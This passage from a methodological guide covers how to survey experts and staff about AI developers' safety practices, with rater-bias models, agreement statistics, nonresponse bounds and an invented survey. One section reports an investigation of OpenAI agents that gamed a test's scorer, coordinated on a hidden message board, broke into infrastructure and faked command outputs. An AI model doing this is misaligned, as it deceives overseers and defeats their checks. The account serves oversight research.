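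Confidentiality probably makes reviewers franker about companies they may have to work with later. The institute could keep most of this benefit and still publish, for each domain, the number of reviewers and the lowest and highest grades they gave each company. Readers would see how much the reviewers disagreed without learning who gave the lowest grades.

### When experts use the same scale differently

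Two experts can give a developer the same grade and mean different things by it. Anchoring vignettes are a way to detect this. A vignette is a short description of an invented case, and every expert rates the same ones along with the real companies. A survey of developers' testing could use these three:

- **Weak:** The developer tests only models that it expects to be dangerous. It has no outside testers.
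- **Middling:** The developer tests every model before release. Outside testers get two days.
- **Strong:** The developer tests every model before release. Outside testers get four weeks and can publish their findings without approval.

Suppose experts P and Q rate these cases and the real developer A from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

| Expert | Weak | Middling | Strong | Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
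| P | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

P and Q both give A a 3. But P rates A the same as the middling vignette, while Q, a stricter marker, rates it between the middling and strong ones, so Q has a higher opinion of A. The researcher can replace each rating of A with its position among the three vignettes. There are seven possible positions, from "worse than weak" to "better than strong". P's answer becomes 4 and Q's becomes 5.

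This works only if the experts understand the vignettes in the same way and judge real companies by the same standard as invented ones. P might be lenient with the companies she knows and strict with the invented ones, and the researcher would then draw the wrong conclusion about her from the vignettes. Some experts also rate the strong case below the middling one, perhaps because they misread it, and then A has no clear position.

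The Varieties of Democracy project, which measures democracy around the world, includes vignettes in a larger statistical model. Most of its experts know one country well, so it has to compare ratings from people who have mostly not rated the same countries. Its model treats a rating as the result of two steps. An expert first forms an impression of the country:

impression = true quality + the expert's random error

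She then turns the impression into a grade using her own cut-offs, so a strict expert might need a much better impression than a lenient expert would before giving a 4.

The researchers use all the ratings to jointly estimate the quality of every country, each expert's cut-offs and the typical size of each expert's error. If an expert consistently marks lower than others on cases they have in common, the model assigns her higher cut-offs and corrects for them. If her marks differ from everyone else's erratically, it assigns her a larger error and gives her ratings less weight. Both corrections require cases that several experts have rated, because when one person rates one country, low marks could mean either that the expert is harsh or that the country is bad. The project therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries, and the vignettes give experts on different countries more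 cases in common.

A model of this kind would be hard to apply to the AI Safety Index. If all seven reviewers graded all nine companies in a domain, there would be 63 grades. The institute uses 13 grades from A+ to F, so each reviewer has 12 cut-offs. The model would have to estimate 84 cut-offs, nine company qualities and seven error sizes, or 100 quantities from 63 grades. Researchers could reduce that number by using only five grades or assuming that reviewers have similar cut-offs, but the estimates would still be rough. Since every reviewer in a domain graded the same companies, one reviewer's strictness does little to distort the ranking there. It mainly affects the letter grades and comparisons between years with different panels.

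Neither vignettes nor the model can correct an error that all the experts share. Suppose P and Q both read that A gives outside testers two weeks, when it gives them only two days. Both will rate A too highly, however well the researcher adjusts for their standards.

The model can even make a shared error worse. For example, four of five experts might rate several developers by reputation and agree closely, while the fifth, who has worked with those developers, gives quite different ratings. The model will tend to treat her disagreement as random error and give her ratings less weight, although she knows the most. It will also assign high confidence to the result because most of the experts agree. The researcher can guard against this by separately examining the ratings of experts with first-hand knowledge before fitting any model.

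### Checking OpenAI's account against its logs

The METR and Redwood investigation in August 2026 went further than most checks on testimony, because the team could read the developer's own logs. OpenAI invited two people from METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI added one of these, on whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that the team could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation, and said that it had not. METR took no payment, as usual, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

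The logs changed the account of why the agents attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's original report as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a test. The logs included the agents' written reasoning, and from them METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents did look for solutions, as Greenblatt notes, so the first account was partly right. The team also used the logs to count those involved, producing figures that no employee could have supplied from memory. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

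The team also checked whether it had all the relevant logs. OpenAI's staff had searched for signs of the intrusion and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 writers were in the transcripts. A sample of 15 is small, but even the top of the 95% interval (about 4% to 48%) implied that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that it had supplied roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, and a new sample indicated that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the messages.

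Any researcher who receives records from a company can use this method if she has a second set of records that the company did not use to select the first, such as a list of alerts to compare with a folder of incident reports. If she picks 20 alerts at random and finds reports for only five of them, she should ask for the missing reports before drawing conclusions.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Those 20 actions served the same purpose as control questions, although the correct answers came from the company under investigation.

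Logs can also be false. The agents faked the output of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which made it an intermediary between them and the logs. The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the model's analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

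Parts of the report rely on OpenAI's statements, which METR marks with phrases such as "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested". These include assurances that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that no critical step was missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July. The report also repeats OpenAI's statement that its own researchers could no longer use the main model. Its footnote cites OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), so a survey team that cited both documents would have only one source for that claim. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in its results for GPT-5, so those results rest partly on the developer's testimony.

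According to OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents using such a board during a test, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or its significance. If a survey had asked them whether the company had seen its agents communicate this way, they would have given an honest but wrong "no". The admission is unflattering, and OpenAI researchers separately told METR that the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May. But OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed questions, so the investigators did not check who knew what.

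A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove text and refuse future access. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was out of scope, was probably more important. METR acknowledges that its concern not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording, but it stands by its conclusions.

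The objections apply more strongly to the choice of questions than to the answers. OpenAI let the investigators return twice and gave them data that showed its first selection was inadequate, which a company trying to hide the facts would be very unlikely to do. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its repairs worked, because the investigators had agreed not to address those matters.

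A second review, which overlapped with the first, shows that better access for evaluators doesn't always give the public more to check. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. A survey team that wants to know whether the fixes work should ask whether anyone outside OpenAI has repeated the attacks since then, and on what date.

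## Combining conflicting answers: a worked survey

A researcher who has traced her sources and checked what she can will often still have conflicting answers. She could average them, count them as votes, or ask the respondents to settle the disagreement among themselves. Each method removes some kinds of error but not others.

### What an average removes

A simple model, much like the one Phillips used for wholesale firms, treats every answer as a sum:

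answer = truth + position bias + individual error

Everyone in the same role shares the position bias, while individual errors differ from person to person and average out to zero. If *b* is the shared bias and *s* the typical individual error, the average of *n* answers from one role has a typical error of √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

Suppose safety staff try to remember when wide use of a model began. They all got the model early, so their answers share a bias of 0.20 months (about six days). Their answers also contain individual memory errors of 0.40 months (about twelve days).

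| Who answers | Typical error of the average, in months |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.45 |
| 4 people in one role | 0.28 |
| 100 people in one role | 0.20 |
| 4 people, one in each of four roles | 0.22 |
| 12 people, three in each of four roles | 0.15 |

Going from four safety staff to a hundred improves the date estimate by less than two and a half days, and even a thousand would leave an error of 0.20. Surveying twelve people across four roles gives a smaller error than surveying a hundred in one role. But the last two rows depend on the optimistic assumption that each role has its own bias of about 0.20 and that these biases are unrelated. If people in all four roles work at the company and want it to look good, they share that part of the bias, and averaging their answers won't remove it.

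*Informants in Organizational Marketing Research* uses the same reasoning to derive a minimum number of informants. Two are enough if their errors are purely random, but if an informant's position affects the answer, the researcher needs at least one from each perspective. The paper also recommends first checking whether a record exists, in which case the researcher should probably use the record.

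### Reliability of 0.80 with the wrong answer

The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average. If one respondent's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar respondents has a reliability of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, four respondents reach 1/1.75 = 0.57 and twelve reach 3/3.75 = 0.80. A researcher would need 27 to reach 0.90.

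These figures measure how closely the average would match the average of another twelve people from the same pool, so they don't measure any bias that is the same at every company.

A bias that varies between companies does more harm, because the formula counts it as a real difference between them. Suppose 15% of the variation in single answers comes from what the companies do, 10% from a bias that colleagues at a company share, and 75% from individual error. One respondent's reliability is then 0.25, because colleagues share the first two components. Averaging twelve answers per company shrinks the individual component from 75 to 6.25 and leaves the other two unchanged. Reliability rises to (15 + 10)/31.25 = 0.80, but what the companies do accounts for only 15/31.25, or 48%, of the variation in their averages. With an unlimited number of respondents, that share would rise only to 60%.

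### Giving some answers more weight

A researcher could give more weight to people who are more confident in their answers. *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research* tested this on 67 marketing students, who ran imaginary companies in groups of two to four. The students, who could win prizes for accuracy, had to recall eight figures, such as prices and advertising budgets that they had just set, and rate their confidence in each from 1 to 9. A plain average of each group's answers was off by 16.3%. Weighting by confidence cut this to 12.8%, and giving the most confident students much more weight cut it further, to 7.9%. The last figure overstates the improvement because the researchers chose the extra weight using the same answers on which they tested it.

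The students had no separate departments or ranks, so they had little reason to share a bias that came from their position. At a developer, the most confident respondent may be a policy officer who knows the rule by heart and assumes that staff followed it.

A second experiment, with 39 students, weighted answers by past accuracy instead of confidence. Accuracy on other forecasts was as useful a weight as confidence, but accuracy at recalling past figures was less useful. Control questions for a safety survey should therefore resemble the real ones.

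The same researchers tried giving more weight to answers near the group's average. This improved the students' results too, but, like the Varieties of Democracy project's model, it can give too little weight to the one person with first-hand knowledge.

### Measuring disagreement

The intraclass correlation compares differences between companies with differences inside them, so it can't measure agreement at a single company. The 0.25 in the Spearman-Brown example is an intraclass correlation. For one company, researchers often use r-wg, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread they would have if people answered at random:

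r-wg = 1 − (variance of the answers / variance of random answers)

If people pick each option equally often on a scale with *A* options, the variance is (*A*² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. An agreement index of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means the answers are as spread out as random ones.

In a hypothetical survey, five evaluation staff and five product managers rate the statement "I could delay a launch to finish a safety test" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The evaluation staff answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the product managers answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The average is 3, which nobody chose. The variance across all ten answers is 3.78, so r-wg is −0.89, but r-wg within each group is 0.90.

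Researchers have often reset negative agreement values to zero, assuming they arise by chance. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) warns that this discards information, because a negative value can indicate two opposed camps. In the example, resetting would hide the most important result, that the people who run the tests feel unable to delay a launch while the people who want to launch feel able to delay it.

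Whether a researcher needs respondents to agree depends on what she is measuring. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, separate properties that all members of a team experience similarly, such as time pressure, from those that a researcher constructs out of individual differences, such as how much the members' ages vary. Only the first kind requires agreement. When it is missing, they recommend looking at how the answers are distributed rather than treating the disagreement as a "fatal flaw". Two peaks suggest subgroups, and one very low rating of how safe it is to speak up may come from someone whom the rest of the team excludes. They cite a study that dropped teams with an agreement index (r-wg) below 0.50, a practice that can discard meaningful differences. A safety survey that did the same could lose the companies where some staff feel safe raising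 concerns and others don't.

When answers about an event with a specific date conflict, either someone is wrong or respondents understood the question differently, and the researcher should find out which before calculating anything.

Nijstad and colleagues also report that people tend to agree more when they rate their team than when they rate their own experience. "Could people here delay a launch?" would therefore probably get a higher r-wg than "Could you?". But respondents to the first question are acting as informants about their colleagues, and some of the extra agreement might come from hearsay.

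High values of r-wg also need careful interpretation. If seven people answer 4 and three answer 5, r-wg is 0.88. But if they all fear that a manager will see their answers, they may never tick anything below 4. Careless answers would then be split evenly between 4 and 5, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 2, and r-wg would fall to 0.07. *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg* (Meyer, Mumford and colleagues, 2014) explains that people under the same pressure tend to err in the same direction, which inflates agreement if the researcher compares their answers with evenly spread random ones. It also points out that the researcher who chooses the comparison has a conflict of interest, because they often want to show that respondents agree.

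Many researchers treat an r-wg of 0.70 as the pass mark. O'Neill traces this number to little more than a phone call in the 1980s. The version of r-wg for several questions also rises with the number of questions, even if people disagree just as much on each. With an average variance of 1.5 on a five-point scale, two questions give 0.40 and ten give 0.77, so adding questions can be enough to pass.

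### What the silent staff could change

All of these calculations use only the answers that arrived. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff reply to a survey and 60 of them, or 30%, say that a manager pressed them to shorten a test. From these answers alone, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if none of the other 800 would have said yes, to 86% (860/1,000), if all of them would have.

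Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, give the general rule. If a share *q* of those invited reply and a share *p* of the replies are "yes", then

*pq* ≤ true share ≤ *pq* + (1 − *q*)

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 80 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 200 answers would give a narrower range, about 24% to 36%, because it covers only random variation in sampling and assumes that staff who didn't reply resemble those who did.

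Horowitz and Manski applied the rule to a US survey of 6,812 young people. Of those who answered a question about work in 1991, 78.0% had a job, but the share in the whole sample could have been anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error moved each limit by only about one percentage point. The survey's standard weights, which are supposed to correct for missing people, gave 79.6%. For that to be right, 86.7% of the missing people must have had jobs, but other research had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be employed. Weights always contain an assumption like this about the people who didn't answer, and it is worth working out what it is. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies commonly publish single figures without any measure of the error from nonresponse.

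A researcher can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption. If she assumes that between 10% and 50% of the 800 who didn't reply would have said yes, the share among all staff is between 14% and 46%. Readers who find those limits too narrow can substitute their own. More replies also narrow the range. If 600 people answer instead of 200, the range without any assumption shrinks from 80 points to 40.

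Changing who counts as invited can also narrow the range, and this is easy to miss. If only 250 people opened the email, the researcher could count only them and report a response rate of 80% and a range of 24% to 44%. Both figures would be correct for those 250 people, but readers could learn very little about the company from them.

For some purposes the lower limit is enough. If the 60 answers are honest, at least 60 people felt pressure to cut a test short, whatever the other 800 experienced.

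### An invented survey

This example is invented. Larkfield is a frontier developer with 4,000 staff, and L4 is its newest model. A researcher asks respondents, "Did outside testing of L4 end before or after wide internal use began?" She also asks how they know and, if they have used L4, what day they first used it.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Before | After | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
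| Company, official response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation staff | 15 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Other staff | 400 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a simple count of those who gave an order, "before" wins by 34 to 19. But this result depends on how many people she emailed, which has no bearing on what happened at L4. If she had invited only 80 other staff and they had replied in the same proportions, six of them would have said "before" and two "after", and "after" would have won overall by 11 to 10.

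Giving each group the same weight doesn't help. "Before" gets 100% from the company, 25% from the evaluation staff and 75% from the other staff who gave an order, for an average of 67%. Weighting by confidence would probably favour "before" too, since the company expressed no doubt in its official response.

The column on how people know, which a vote ignores, is more useful. Of the 40 other staff who gave an order, 33 ticked "how we usually work" or had read an announcement, and seven had heard from a colleague. None of them saw the outside tests. The 40 who ticked "don't know" answered accurately, and leaving them out of the percentages would let those more willing to guess determine the result.

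Nine of the evaluation staff had worked with the outside tester and had seen other teams use L4 while the tests were still running. Two of the three who disagreed worked on another project and based their answers on the company's safety framework. The third had also worked with the tester, but thought use became "wide" only when the whole company had access.

The nine are the best witnesses, but they sit together and may have talked about it, so the researcher looks for records. The evaluator doesn't know when staff got L4 but can give the dates of its own access from its invoice. The engineer who controls access to Larkfield's models exports the deployment log, which records who could use L4 each day.

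| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 35 people who train and test models get L4 | Deployment log |
| 4 March | Outside evaluator's access begins | Invoice |
| 10 March | 620 people in six other teams get L4 for their normal work | Deployment log |
| 20 March | Outside evaluator's access ends | Invoice |
| 26 March | All remaining staff get L4 | Deployment log |

The log comes from Larkfield, so she compares it with the survey. Eleven of the other staff who replied belong to the six teams. Before anyone mentioned a log, ten of them had written that they first used L4 on 10 or 11 March. The eleventh wrote 12 March. They were reporting their own experience, and a false log would have had to match their answers.

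The order of events is now clear, and the company and the nine evaluation staff don't disagree about it. They differ on when use became "wide". The company counts from 26 March, when everybody had L4, so by its definition the tests came before wide use. The nine count from 10 March, when six teams started using L4 for ordinary work, so by theirs the tests ended after wide use had begun.

An average would have hidden this. If everyone who said "before" was thinking of 26 March and everyone who said "after" was thinking of 10 March, the average date for the start of wide use is 20 March. The tests ended that day, so the survey would have reported that wide use began the same day, even though no employee's access to L4 changed then.

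The researcher might instead ask the company's policy officer and an evaluation engineer to meet and agree on an answer. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar with sales managers and fleet managers at a vehicle rental company. According to *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research*, the agreed answers were closer to the original answers of the sales managers, who ranked higher. At Larkfield, the engineer would probably accept 26 March. It is safer to ask each of them separately what they meant by "wide".

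### Who decides what "wide" means

Published definitions don't settle the matter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, but sets no minimum number of people who must have access. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "many teams" is closer to what the nine meant, but Larkfield could argue that six teams, or 620 of 4,000 people, aren't many.

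The same problem can arise with real models. The think tank IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before "broader internal agentic deployment". The word "broader" allows for some narrower use before the review. If a survey asked whether the review came before internal use, two employees who knew all the dates could answer differently.

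The researcher should choose her threshold before she sees any dates, because otherwise she can decide who was right. She could, for instance, count use as wide once 100 people outside the training and testing teams can use a model for normal work. By that rule, L4 was in wide use on 10 March, and the outside tests ended ten days too late. If she has already seen the log, it is fairer to report the events without the word:

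*Outside tests of L4 ended ten days after 620 staff in six teams got the model for normal work, and six days before the rest of the company did.*

She can add that Larkfield answered "before" because it counts from company-wide access. If Larkfield's framework promises outside tests before "wide" use but never defines the word, that is also a finding, because the company could keep the promise by changing what it means by "wide".

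*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If developers regularly published how many staff could use each model on each date, researchers wouldn't need to ask anyone when use became wide.

### What the report has to disclose

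Readers of the Larkfield survey need enough detail to be able to reach a different conclusion from the researcher's. The table lists the minimum detail, again with invented entries.

| What to disclose | Entry for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Roles | One official response, which the policy and legal teams approved; 12 evaluation staff; 80 other staff; one outside evaluator |
| Recruitment | Evaluation staff from the contributor list in L4's technical report; other staff at random from a professional networking site; the company and evaluator by email |
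| Response rates | 12 of 15 evaluation staff (80%); 80 of 400 other staff (20%); both organisations |
| Basis of knowledge | Nine evaluation staff saw both the tests and the wider use; no other staff saw the tests |
| Conflicts of interest | Ten of the 12 evaluation staff own Larkfield shares; the evaluator gets 30% of its income from Larkfield; a foundation with shares in a rival paid for the survey |
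| Results by group | The full table of answers, including "don't know", before any combined figure |

Response rates should be reported alongside how respondents were recruited, because a rate of 80% would be much less reassuring if Larkfield had picked the 15 people. The rate for other staff should also be reported with the number invited, 400, so that readers can calculate the limits. Among those 400 people, the share who would say "before" could be anywhere from 7.5% to 87.5%. That range would matter if the survey were about what staff believe, but it has no bearing on what happened on 10 March.

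The disclosed conflicts of interest should include the researcher's own. Conflicts don't make an answer wrong, but knowing about them helps readers judge which answers to trust more. The evaluation staff who own shares gave the less flattering answer, which makes it more believable. But the funder might have liked that answer, so readers have good reason to ask for the log and the invoice.

If the researcher combines groups at all, she should state the weights, when she chose them and what the result would be with other reasonable weights. For ratings on a scale, Nijstad and colleagues recommend publishing r-wg together with the intraclass correlation for single answers and for averages. She should also state what she assumed random answers would look like, because changing that assumption alone can move r-wg from 0.88 to 0.07. Her report should include the exact wording of each question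 and the definition of every disputed term.

Full disclosure can conflict with anonymity. The third dissenting evaluator's reason would help readers, but Larkfield could probably work out who gave it. The researcher can leave that person out and instead publish the company's definition of "wide", which explains the disagreement just as well.
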